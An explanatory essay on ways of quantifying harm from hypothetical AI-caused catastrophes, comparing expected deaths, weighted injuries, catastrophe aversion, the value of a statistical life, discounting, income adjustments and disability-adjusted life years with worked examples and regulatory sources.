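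If B's 10 million covers only direct deaths, scaling it up by the COVID-19 ratio gives between 370 and 400 expected deaths a year instead of 300. If the 10 million is based on reported deaths, the result is about 800. The ratio is rough, since the count of excess deaths includes some from unrelated causes and is lowered by the deaths that lockdowns prevented.

Cyberattacks raise the same issue. The example assumes that A's large cyber loss kills nobody. If hospital shutdowns led to 50 deaths each time, A's total would rise from 20 to 30.

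Injuries need a decision of their own, because a plain death count ignores them. The British rail industry combines the two in a measure called fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI). Under the weights published by the industry's safety body, RSSB, one death equals 8 "specified" injuries (a legal category of serious injury) or 40 injuries in a less serious hospital category. Suppose A's attack caused 2,000 specified injuries and 4,000 hospital injuries as well as 1,000 deaths:

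1,000 + 2,000 / 8 + 4,000 / 40 = 1,350

At a 2% yearly chance, A's score is 27 FWI a year. Reporting this as 27 expected deaths would mislead readers.

The weights are judgements about how bad an injury is compared with a death. If the 51 badly injured survivors who would meet California's casualty test all had specified injuries, they would count as about six deaths under the rail weights. According to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), the industry changed its categories and weights in January 2021, mainly to match the rules on reporting injuries. A railway's score could therefore change even if it hurt the same number of people.

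### Deaths as the headline

Deaths have some advantages as a headline unit. People can count them, at least roughly, and check a forecast against what happened. Official counts can be far too low, as in India during COVID-19, where excess deaths were about ten times the reported number, but a total for economic damage involves many more choices about what to include.

Counting deaths also doesn't require putting a dollar value on life. The forum post's estimate requires a dollar value per death, and according to the post, the values governments use vary by country because governments have different resources. Expected deaths give a farmer in Malawi and a banker in London the same weight. Because they also weight a child and a 90-year-old equally, some analysts prefer to count lost years of healthy life.

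An estimate of expected deaths leaves out economic harm. Developer A has a 20% yearly chance of causing a $30 billion loss, or $6 billion a year in expectation, but A's 20 expected deaths don't include this loss. Developer D has zero expected deaths, so a regulator who saw only this column would have no reason to look at D.

### One disaster or many accidents

Expected deaths also don't distinguish steady losses from a rare disaster, and people disagree about whether that difference should count. Catastrophe aversion is the preference for steady losses over a gamble with the same expected total, such as preferring 100,000 certain deaths a year to a 1% yearly chance of 10 million. People also use the term for the belief that 10 million deaths in one year are worse than 10 million spread over a century.

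The case for giving extra weight to very large death tolls rests mostly on what happens after the deaths. A country that loses 100,000 people a year can keep its hospitals and food supply running and learn from early accidents how to prevent later ones, but one that loses 10 million in a year may be unable to do either. Some regulators already act on a similar view, as the Dutch nuclear limit shows.

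Opponents reply that each victim loses just as much either way, and that giving extra weight to large accidents leads to more deaths if it diverts money from preventing more deaths in small ones. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney raised another problem, that aversion to catastrophe conflicts with sharing risk fairly. Suppose one policy would certainly kill a named one of two people, and a second would give each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. Both policies have one expected death, and most people would call the second fairer. But the second has a 25% chance of killing both people, so anyone who strictly wants to avoid the larger toll must choose the first.

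Research on people's preferences also supports catastrophe aversion less than the regulations suggest. A review by Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich, *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), found more evidence against such a preference than for it. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued that no formula based on the number of deaths alone could capture an accident's effect on society. A small accident can have a huge effect if people take it as a warning of worse to come, as they might with a new kind of reactor.

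An analyst who still wants to build in a premium can raise each death toll N to a power a before multiplying by its probability p:

weighted harm = sum of p × N^a

With a = 1 this is expected deaths, and B scores 15 times as high as A. With a = 1.2, B scores about 95 times as high, and with a = 2, the exponent implied by the Dutch rule, it scores 150,000 times as high. Nobody has a good way to choose a, and small changes in it affect the estimate more than almost everything else does.

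Many of the practical arguments for a premium concern harms that an analyst can estimate directly. If B's toll already includes deaths from overloaded hospitals, and a separate figure covers lost output, adding a premium for the same effects counts them twice. The remaining argument is that concentrated deaths are worse in themselves, and there is little evidence for that. It seems better to leave the sum unweighted and show the spread separately, for example in a chart of accident frequency against number of deaths.

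Large death tolls also move readers less than they should. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People wanted about eleven times as many lives saved for the same grant because they were judging the share of victims saved more than the number.

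Expected deaths can make this worse because multiplying the toll by its probability gives readers a much smaller number. B's 300 expected deaths a year sounds like a modest road-safety problem, but B will probably cause no deaths in any given year and could cause 10 million. A headline figure of 300 should appear next to the probability and toll used to calculate it.

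## Converting deaths into money

Developer A has 20 expected deaths and $6 billion of expected economic loss a year. Developer B has 300 expected deaths and $0.3 billion of expected loss. Adding deaths to dollars requires a dollar value per death. Regulators use the value of a statistical life (VSL).

### From a small risk to a value per death

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $142 to remove that risk. The hazard would kill one of them on average.

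100,000 people × 1/100,000 = 1 expected death

100,000 people × $142 = $14.2 million

If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk of death by 0.00001, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the group's value of a statistical life (VSL). Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in risk gives the same figure: $142 / 0.00001 = $14.2 million.

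Each person in the group has only said what a tiny change in their own odds of dying is worth, and nobody has agreed to die for $14.2 million. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), the term "value of a statistical life" often causes misunderstanding because analysts use it to value reductions in risk, not life as such.

The same arithmetic works for Developer B. If everyone is equally exposed, B's pandemic gives each of the world's 8 billion people about a 1 in 27 million chance of dying in a given year. At $14.2 million per death, removing that risk is worth 53 cents a person, or about $4.26 billion in all.

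The method assumes that what people would pay rises in proportion to the reduction in risk. In the Department of Transportation's example, someone who would pay $1,000 to cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would pay $5,000 to cut it by 5 in 10,000. The assumption fails once the payment takes a large share of a person's income, so the VSL is a poor guide to valuing extinction.

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a death at the victim's expected earnings. This method assigned almost no cost to a pensioner's death, and it ignored that people don't value their relatives mainly for their wages.

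### Wages and surveys

Most official US estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from pay. If roofers run an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death and earn $1,000 more a year than similar workers in safer jobs, their VSL is $10 million. Economists estimate this pay difference from large datasets, after adjusting for other factors that affect pay. They also have to assume that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are.

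The Department of Transportation set its current method in 2013, after a panel of five economists unanimously advised it to use only recent wage studies based on the national census of workplace deaths. The department found 15 such studies and used nine, whose estimates ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million and averaged $9.14 million in 2012 dollars.

The selection is open to question because the department dropped two estimates, of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, for looking implausibly high. It dropped another, of $8.9 million, because the researchers had measured risk by occupation alone. The other three studies gave no figure for workers as a whole. The average of all 12 estimates is $12.4 million, a third more than the official figure, but the median is $9.4 million, so the department's figure looks reasonable.

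Estimates can vary as much within a study as between studies. One of the nine studies produced estimates from $5.2 million to $12.9 million, depending on the statistical model. The department therefore asks analysts to repeat their calculations with a low and a high VSL, which were $5.4 million and $13.4 million in 2015 dollars. It warns them not to attach probabilities to that range.

The main alternative is a survey in which researchers describe a risk and ask people what they would pay to reduce it. Surveys can cover hazards that no job involves, but the answers are hypothetical, and the amounts often don't rise in proportion to the risk. Someone who offers $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk and $150 to remove a risk twice as large has a VSL of $10 million by the first answer and $7.5 million by the second.

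Wage studies measure how much extra pay working adults accept for a higher chance of a fatal accident at work. Applying them to AI risk requires extrapolating, because a pandemic would also kill children and retired people, often after days of illness. The department uses one value regardless of the victims' age or income or the type of risk. That is partly a policy choice, and the wage data can't show whether people would pay more to avoid an engineered virus than a fall from a roof.

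### Current values

The department updates its figure each year with the formula

VSL now = VSL then × (prices now / prices then) × (real income now / real income then)^ε

The exponent ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. The department sets it at 1. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose 3.23% and real earnings 1.79%, which took the VSL from $9.1 million to $9.6 million:

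9.1 × 1.0323 × 1.0179 = 9.6

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, still updated) gives a value of $14.2 million for a 2025 base year.

An estimate in dollars therefore grows even when the danger doesn't. B's 300 expected deaths would have been valued at $2.73 billion in 2012 dollars and are valued at $4.26 billion in 2025 dollars. It also takes fewer deaths to reach a fixed dollar limit. At the department's rate, $1 billion was equivalent to 110 deaths in 2012 and is equivalent to 71 now.

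Other agencies use different values. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods, adopted a value of $26 million for children, double its adult value of about $13 million. British transport officials use between £2 million and £3 million, less than a third of the American figure.

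The table adds expected deaths at each US rate to expected economic loss. At $14.2 million per death the sums are:

A: 20 × $14.2 million + $6 billion = $6.28 billion a year

B: 300 × $14.2 million + $0.3 billion = $4.56 billion a year

| Source of the value | Value per death | A's monetized harm a year | B's monetized harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency, as used by Righetti | $8.75 million | $6.18 billion | $2.93 billion |
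| EPA | $11.7 million | $6.23 billion | $3.81 billion |
| CPSC, adults | $13 million | $6.26 billion | $4.20 billion |
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | $6.28 billion | $4.56 billion |

The agencies' values are in different years' dollars, so some of the spread is due to inflation. B has 15 times as many expected deaths as A, yet A has the larger monetized harm in every row. A's total hardly changes because about 95% of it was already in dollars before deaths were converted, whereas deaths make up 93% of B's total in the last row.

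### Injuries and lost earnings

The Department of Transportation values an injury as a fraction of a death. It grades injuries on a medical severity scale and estimates how much healthy life the average victim at each grade loses.

| Severity | Fraction of a death | Value at $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
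| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |

Each injured person counts once, at the grade of their worst injury. Suppose A's attack left 2,000 people with serious injuries and 4,000 with moderate ones:

2,000 × 0.105 + 4,000 × 0.047 = 398

The injuries are equivalent to 398 deaths. The British rail weights gave 350 equivalent deaths for an attack with the same numbers of injured, although the two systems define their categories differently. At a 2% yearly chance, the injuries add $113 million a year to A's monetized harm.

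An analyst who adds victims' lost earnings to the economic loss counts part of those earnings twice, because the VSL already covers that part. The amount people would pay to avoid dying reflects, among other things, the income they would have lived on. The Department of Transportation similarly treats reduced income after an injury as part of what potential victims would pay to avoid the injury.

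Some official estimates combine economic costs, such as medical bills and lost productivity, with injury values based on the value of a statistical life (VSL). The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which oversees truck and bus safety, does this in its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). An analyst who uses a table like this has to check whether it already excludes the overlap between the two.

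To remove it, the analyst subtracts the victims' own lost take-home pay and keeps the costs that fall on other people. Those include damaged property, emergency response, the output of businesses that close, medical bills paid by insurers, and the taxes the victims would have paid. Suppose B's $10 trillion loss includes future earnings of $500,000 for each of the 10 million dead, of which $100,000 would have gone in tax. The overlap is $400,000 each, or $4 trillion:

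0.00003 × ($10 trillion − $4 trillion) = $0.18 billion

B's monetized harm falls by less than 3%, from $4.56 billion to $4.44 billion. Analysts should still make the correction, because it matters more when the value per death is low.

### Setting harm against the cost of safeguards

Federal agencies mostly use the VSL to compare a rule's benefits with its costs. Executive orders dating back to the Carter and Reagan administrations require this comparison for major rules. According to the Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* (2025), all of the department's rules must have an economic analysis, though only some of those analyses use the VSL.

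The instructions are in Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. The version in force dates from September 2003. OMB issued a replacement in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the replacement applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. The White House (2025) then ordered OMB to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did on February 12, 2025. A White House list of OMB memoranda up to June 2026 shows no later change.

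The 2003 circular lets agencies choose the value. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the circular cites academic estimates from $1 million to $10 million but recommends none of them. The top of that range is about $16 million in 2023 dollars.

The choice of circular also affects the value of preventing deaths years from now, because it sets the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future benefits. Under the 2003 version they use 3% and 7%, which reduce the value of preventing a death ten years from now from $14.2 million to $10.6 million or $7.2 million. At the 1.7% that OMB proposed in its 2023 draft, it would be worth $12 million.

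The comparison with costs is the best argument for reporting AI risk in money. Suppose a safeguard costing $500 million a year would halve the chance of B's pandemic. It would prevent 150 expected deaths and $0.15 billion of expected loss a year:

150 × $14.2 million + $0.15 billion = $2.28 billion

The benefit is more than four times the cost. An estimate in expected deaths alone can't settle the question, because someone still has to decide whether preventing 150 deaths is worth $500 million. Using dollars also lets a regulator count both benefits of a safeguard that reduces fraud and deaths.

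If the safeguard cost $3 billion a year, whether its benefit exceeded its cost would depend on the value per death. At $14.2 million, it would not. The top of the Department of Transportation's range is about $19.8 million if it has risen in step with the central value. At that value the benefit is $3.12 billion, so the safeguard narrowly passes. The department tells officials not to treat its values as a line between justified and unjustified actions, and a result this close is a good reason to follow that advice.

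Some laws don't let regulators base their decisions on this comparison. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. The agency still published the comparison for decades to satisfy the executive orders.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that its past practice often gave the public "false precision and confidence". Marshall Burke, an environmental economist at Stanford, told the New York Times that the agency was in effect putting zero value on human life. An EPA spokesperson replied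 that not monetizing a harm isn't the same as not considering it.

The spokesperson is right in principle, but the rule's costs are still stated in dollars, and a reader comparing two columns will tend to treat an empty one as zero. The value of preventing deaths can be large. In 2024 the EPA projected that a tighter limit on fine particles could prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032, worth about $53 billion at $11.7 million each.

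Removing the dollar figure doesn't make the estimate more certain either, because much of the uncertainty is about how many people the pollution kills. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026), from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, calls the agency's arguments unsupported and out of step with established practice. The complaint about false precision has more force for forecasts of AI catastrophe, which are far less certain than air pollution estimates, but publishing the range is a better response than removing the dollar figure.

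### Children

In April 2024 the CPSC told its analysts to value the death of anyone under 18 at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), and went back to one value for all ages. The withdrawal notice describes the doubling as a sensitivity analysis, an alternative calculation that shows how much an assumption matters. Lisa Robinson, a Harvard researcher who co-wrote the review behind the policy, had objected that the 2023 draft included the doubling in the main results.

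Much of the criticism concerned the evidence. The review relied on four surveys, some by the same researchers, and the respondents included parents in Milan and Orlando. The surveys asked about deaths from cancer, respiratory disease and contaminated food, which don't resemble the accidents the CPSC regulates. Some of the differences between adults and children were not statistically significant.

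With a base value of $14.2 million, the rule would also make the value of a death drop from $28.4 million to $14.2 million on a person's eighteenth birthday. Robinson thought it unrealistic for the value to halve overnight and then stay constant for the rest of life. The Commission added that a court might strike down rules based on the new method, and that doubling the value for children could look like a way of inflating benefits to justify rules it already wanted.

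The opposite adjustment has been no more successful. In 2003 the EPA applied a lower value to the lives of people over 65, and after a public outcry agencies stopped trying to make such adjustments.

These objections show that the evidence for doubling was thin, but not that parents value children's safety no more than their own. For AI risk, the question matters most for pandemics, because some viruses kill mainly the old and others also kill the young. If 30% of B's victims were children and each counted double, the value of B's deaths would rise by 30%, to $5.54 billion. Counting lost years of life would also give children more weight, without a sudden drop at 18.

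### Income and country

Richer people pay more for safety, so the VSL rises with income. The income elasticity in the updating formula measures how fast it rises. The Department of Transportation used 0.55 until 2013, although studies published in 2004 and 2010 had found values between 1.3 and 1.6. It then raised the elasticity only to 1 because the research was unsettled.

That choice has little effect on yearly updates within one country. It matters far more when analysts carry an American value to a country with a tenth of the income:

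| Income elasticity | Calculation | Value per death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $14.2 million × 0.1^0.55 | $4.0 million |
| 1 | $14.2 million × 0.1 | $1.4 million |
| 1.44 | $14.2 million × 0.1^1.44 | $0.5 million |

The highest result is about eight times the lowest. Ted Miller compared values between countries in 2000 and found an income elasticity close to 1, which means the value of a life is roughly proportional to income. If it is exactly proportional, the average value across all people equals the value at average income. Output per person worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American figure at market exchange rates, so the world average value is about $2.4 million. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises it to about $4 million.

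At $2.4 million per death, B's 300 expected deaths come to about $0.7 billion. Its monetized harm drops from $4.56 billion to about $1 billion, even though B is just as dangerous as before.

Economists and governments fought over this kind of adjustment in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, was completing its second assessment. A chapter led by the British economist David Pearce reported estimates of climate damage that valued a death at $1.5 million in a rich country and $150,000 in a poor one. At those rates, 300 deaths would count as $450 million in rich countries and $45 million in poor ones.

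Campaigners from the Global Commons Institute in London and delegates from developing countries objected that the method put a lower value on the lives of climate change victims because they were poor, even though rich countries had produced most of the emissions. The economists replied that the figures described what people were able and willing to pay for their own safety and did not measure anyone's worth. They refused to rewrite the chapter. Governments then approved a summary that stressed the lack of agreement on how to value deaths across countries.

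The economists' defence is strong when the people at risk also pay for the protection. A poor country that spent $14.2 million to prevent each road death would have to take the money from clinics, schools and food, which its citizens might value more. The defence is much weaker when somebody else creates the risk. B's pandemic would kill people in Malawi who never used B's models, and their low incomes are no reason for B to take fewer precautions to protect them.

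Analysts can respond in two main ways. They can use one value for everyone, as the Department of Transportation does within the United States, or give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. OMB added such weights to its 2023 circular. *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, by the economist Kip Viscusi, calls them the circular's most problematic component. His *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function* also argues that the 2023 guidance moved policy analysis away from efficiency and towards redistribution. OMB dropped the weights when it restored the 2003 version.

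Under simple assumptions the two responses lead to the same decision. Write a person's VSL as k × Y, where Y is their income, and weight each dollar by average world income divided by Y. The person's own income cancels, so every death counts as k times average world income, or about $2.4 million. The weights must also apply to costs. If Americans on average incomes pay for B's $500 million safeguard, each of their dollars has a weight of about one sixth, and the cost counts as about $83 million:

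Weighted: 150 deaths × $2.4 million / $83 million = about 4.3

Unweighted: 150 deaths × $14.2 million / $500 million = about 4.3

An analyst who uses the American value for every victim and leaves the cost unadjusted gets the same ratio as one who applies the weights throughout. Mixing the two methods, by valuing foreign deaths according to local incomes while counting an American developer's costs in full, would wrongly make safeguards look about six times less worthwhile than either consistent method does.

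Viscusi's objection to redistribution is stronger within a country, where a government can tax the rich and help the poor directly, than for the world as a whole, which has no such system. He also asked OMB to have analysts report domestic benefits whenever they report global ones, which is sensible for AI estimates too. American deaths would account for only about $0.17 billion of B's $4.26 billion a year.

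## Counting lost years of healthy life

At the Department of Transportation's rate, Developer B's 300 expected deaths are worth $4.26 billion a year whether the victims are schoolchildren or people in their eighties. Many people think a death at 10 is a greater loss than one at 85. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) reflects that view by measuring harm in years instead of deaths. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or worse health.

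The World Health Organization (WHO) reports the burden of every major disease this way. WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) defines the total as a sum of two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the years each victim had left. Years lived with disability are the number of people affected, multiplied by how long the condition lasts and by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Someone who dies with 40 years left loses 40 DALYs. Someone who lives 40 years with a treated spinal injury below the neck (weight 0.296) loses about 12. This common scale lets researchers compare drowning, which mostly kills, with cataracts, which only disable.

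The number of years lost to a death depends on the life table. WHO uses a standard life expectancy at birth of 92 years, according to Our World in Data (2024). A child's death in Malawi therefore counts for as many DALYs as one in Japan. With national life tables, the Malawian child's death would count for fewer, which would bring back the dispute over assigning a lower value to poor people's deaths.

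WHO's yearly figures count everyone living with a condition in that year. An analyst forecasting a single attack should instead count the full course of each survivor's illness, or the estimate will omit any disability after the first year.

### Where disability weights come from

Most analysts use the weights from the Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running international project to measure ill health. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* explains that, for the 1996 edition, a panel of ten health experts judged 483 conditions by weighing extending the lives of healthy people against extending the lives of people with a given condition. Critics objected to the method and to the panel, whose members came mostly from rich countries.

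The project surveyed the public for its 2010 edition. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) combined those surveys with new ones in four European countries, for about 60,900 respondents in all. The main question describes two imaginary people in a few plain words each and asks which is healthier. If respondents split evenly, the two conditions probably do similar damage to health, and if nearly everyone agrees, one does much more damage than the other. A statistical model is then used to estimate from the answers how much 235 conditions differ in severity.

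Those answers don't show how any condition compares with death, so the researchers used a question from the 2010 web survey that asked people to compare health programmes. If someone thinks that preventing 5,000 lifelong cases of an illness does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the implied weight is 1,000 / 5,000, or 0.2. The whole scale from 0 to 1 therefore depends on a web sample in which 93% of respondents had higher education.

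The resulting weights run from 0.003 for mildly impaired distance vision to 0.778 for acute schizophrenia, with a median of 0.128. They are sensitive to wording. In 2010 the description of complete hearing loss didn't mention difficulty in communicating with other people, and its weight was 0.033. The weight rose to 0.215 when that was added. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* found 0.669 for the same condition. Forty years of deafness would count as 1.3, 8.6 or 27 DALYs, depending on which weight is used.

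Weights from other countries differ less dramatically from the global set. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, a survey of 37,318 people, 55 of 226 weights differed from the global ones by more than a factor of two. For *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) asked the same kind of question in Lavender Hill, a poor part of Cape Town. Their weights differed significantly from the 2010 global set, according to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*.

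These disagreements hardly affect an estimate like B's, where nearly all the harm is death. They matter a great deal when most victims survive.

### DALYs and quality-adjusted life years

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is closely related to the DALY and often confused with it. A QALY is a year lived in full health, so treatments add QALYs, while diseases cause DALYs. A weight of 1 means full health when calculating QALYs but death on the disability scale used for DALYs.

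QALYs and DALYs also differ in how they count a death. The US health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) estimates that an American aged 40 can expect 40.7 more years of life but only 33.6 more QALYs, because the average person's health falls short of perfect. A death at 40 therefore counts as 33.6 QALYs lost, whereas a DALY count includes every lost year in full. An analyst who used the QALY figure in a DALY count would understate the loss from that death by about a sixth.

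### Developer B with younger and older victims

Suppose B's pandemic mostly kills people with 50 years left:

300 × 50 = 15,000 DALYs a year

If it mostly kills people with 12 years left:

300 × 12 = 3,600 DALYs a year

Expected deaths are the same in both cases, and so is B's monetized harm if every death is assigned the same dollar value. Measured in DALYs, the pandemic among younger people is more than four times as bad.

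To put a dollar value on a DALY, analysts usually divide the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the years an average person has left. With a VSL of $14.2 million and a round 40 years, each life-year is worth $355,000.

15,000 × $355,000 = $5.3 billion

3,600 × $355,000 = $1.3 billion

Using $14.2 million for every death gives $4.26 billion, which lies between the two because that value is right for victims with exactly 40 years left. A 10-year-old with 70 years left would count as $24.9 million. That is nearly double, as in the approach for children that the Consumer Product Safety Commission tried and dropped, but here the value declines gradually with age.

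Dividing by 40 assumes that a year is worth the same at every age, and there is little evidence for that. According to Kearsley, people in the studies behind the health department's VSL were 40 on average. Those studies can't show whether an 80-year-old would pay only 30% as much to avoid the same risk.

### What a year is worth

Kearsley's own value per life-year is much higher than $355,000, because the department discounts future years. At 3% a year, the 40.7 years that a 40-year-old can expect are worth only 23.1 years today:

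$14.1 million / 23.1 = $611,000

At 7% they are worth 13.7 years, and the value rises to $1.03 million. An analyst who uses either value must discount the victims' years at the same rate. Multiplying $611,000 by B's undiscounted 15,000 DALYs gives $9.2 billion, almost twice the correct $4.7 billion.

Health services and grant-makers use far lower prices. For about two decades, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what treatments the health service in England should fund, generally accepted those that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, adopted $100,000 per DALY in 2021. The table applies each price to B, treating a QALY as equal to a DALY and assuming that victims would have lived 50 or 12 more years.

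| Source of the price | Price per year | B, victims with 50 years left | B, victims with 12 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, upper figure | About $40,000 | $0.6 billion | $0.14 billion |
| Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | $1.5 billion | $0.36 billion |
| $14.2 million over 40 years | $355,000 | $5.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| US health department, 3% discounting | $611,000 | $4.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
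| US health department, 7% discounting | $1.03 million | $4.3 billion | $2.5 billion |

Discounting narrows the gap between the two groups because it gives less weight to years in the distant future, which only the young would have lived to see. At 7%, the younger victims count for less than twice as much as the older ones. A high discount rate can therefore remove much of the reason for counting years instead of deaths.

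The prices differ so much because NICE's figure reflects a fixed budget, in which money spent on one drug is not available for another patient, while the American figures estimate what people would pay for their own safety. The American approach fits B better, since a developer would pay for B's safeguards out of its revenue. A government that paid for them from its health budget would have a good reason to use NICE's lower price.

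### Past pandemics

Outbreaks differ enough in the ages of their victims that counting deaths and counting years of life lost can give quite different comparisons. *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* attributes 612 deaths in the Netherlands to the 2009 influenza pandemic, against an average of 1,956 a year for seasonal influenza. Seasonal influenza killed more than three times as many people, but the years of life lost were close, at 15,845 for the pandemic and 17,908 for an average season. That is about 26 years lost per pandemic death and about 9 per seasonal death.

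The 1918 influenza killed about 50 million people, and *Human determinants of age-dependent patterns of death from infection* calls it the only known pandemic with a separate peak in death rates among young adults, at ages 25 to 34. *Coronavirus as the Possible Causative Agent of the 1889–1894 Pandemic* reports that people over 55 accounted for only 12.1% of the 1918 influenza deaths, compared with 44.9% in Paris in the pandemic that began in 1889.

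Covid-19 mostly killed older people, though not only the very old. In *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries*, Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and colleagues (2021) counted 20.5 million years of life lost by January 6, 2021, or about 16 for each death. Three quarters of those years came from people who died before 75.

The next table gives B's 300 deaths the age pattern of each outbreak.

| Age pattern | Years lost per death | B's DALYs a year |
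|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | About 45 | 13,600 |
| Paris, 1889–1890 | About 33 | 9,900 |
| 2009 influenza, Netherlands | 26 | 7,800 |
| Covid-19, 81 countries | 16 | 4,800 |
| Seasonal influenza, Netherlands | 9 | 2,700 |

The top two rows are crude because they assume that every victim under 55 would have had 50 years left and every older victim 12. That might be true of B's victims today, but people in 1918 had shorter lives ahead of them. Even so, a virus with the 1918 pattern would do nearly three times as much harm as one with the Covid-19 pattern for the same number of deaths.

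Comparisons of whole pandemics often mix this effect with the size of the death toll. *On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* estimates that the loss of life per person was about 30 times greater in 1918 than in 2020, but much of that gap is because the 1918 virus killed a larger share of the population. Some of the gap may also be due to causes other than influenza. Finland fought a civil war in 1918, and Finnish men lost an average of 246.5 days of life that year, compared with 42.4 for Finnish women.

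Nobody can know the age pattern of deaths from a virus that doesn't exist yet. An analyst who reports B's risk in DALYs has to assume one, so the DALY figure is less certain than the death count it is based on.

### Survivors

Unlike expected deaths, DALYs count people who fall ill but survive, whether or not they fully recover. Suppose an engineered virus kills nobody but gives 10 million people a severe infection for two weeks, and 1 million of them then have a year of fatigue, insomnia and unstable moods. Salomon and colleagues give weights of 0.133 for a severe infection and 0.219 for these after-effects.

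Acute illness: 10 million × 0.133 × 2/52 = 51,000 DALYs

After-effects: 1 million × 0.219 × 1 = 219,000 DALYs

The outbreak causes 270,000 DALYs, the same as 6,750 deaths of people with 40 years left to live. At a 1% yearly chance, that is 2,700 expected DALYs a year, three quarters of B's total when its victims are old, but no expected deaths. The acute illness affects ten times as many people as the after-effects but accounts for less than a fifth of the DALYs, so the estimate depends mostly on how many survivors stay ill and for how long. A second year of after-effects would add another 219,000 DALYs.

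A lasting injury can count for more DALYs than a death. Severe long-term brain damage has a disability weight of 0.637, so 40 years of it amounts to about 25 DALYs, more than twice as many as the death of someone with 12 years left to live.

### Harms outside health

DALYs count only lost health. Developer A's $30 billion cyber loss would add no DALYs unless people fell ill or died as a result, and the same is true of a stolen election or the collapse of a court system. Salomon and colleagues designed their weights to measure lost health rather than the wider loss of welfare, so they asked survey respondents who is healthier, not whose life is going better.

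A healthy political prisoner therefore loses no DALYs. Developer D's permanent disempowerment also scores zero, unless an analyst invents a disability weight for loss of control. An estimate that covers both a pandemic and a cyberattack can use DALYs instead of a death count, but it still needs a separate dollar figure for economic loss.

### The old and the disabled

The main moral objection to DALYs is that they value some people's lives less than others'. In the B example, four deaths among people with 12 years left count for slightly less than one death among people with 50. The earliest version of the measure also gave extra weight to years lived in early and middle adulthood, but the Global Burden of Disease study has since dropped that weighting.

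Defenders reply that the measure treats every year equally and that young people lose more of them. Someone who dies at 80 has already had the decades that a 30-year-old victim would lose, and everyone who reaches old age was once young and gained from the same rule. I find this persuasive for choosing between medical treatments, but less so for a risk that a company imposes on other people.

A pensioner killed by B's virus is wronged as much as a student killed by it. The 2003 outcry over the Environmental Protection Agency's lower value for the lives of people aged 70 and over suggests that much of the public agrees.

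Disabled people also object that the weights can make saving their lives count for less. If blindness has a weight of 0.187, an analyst could say that saving a blind person with 50 years left gains only 50 × (1 − 0.187), or about 41 healthy years. QALY calculations work this way, so a treatment that extends life looks less worthwhile for a disabled patient than for other patients. Most of the people who set the weights also have not lived with the conditions they judge.

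Disability weights are usually defended as measures of lost health, not of a person's worth. Setting every weight near zero would also hurt disabled people, because preventing or treating their conditions would then appear to achieve almost nothing. These arguments support weighting an illness that an attack causes, but they don't justify counting the death of someone who was already disabled as a smaller loss.

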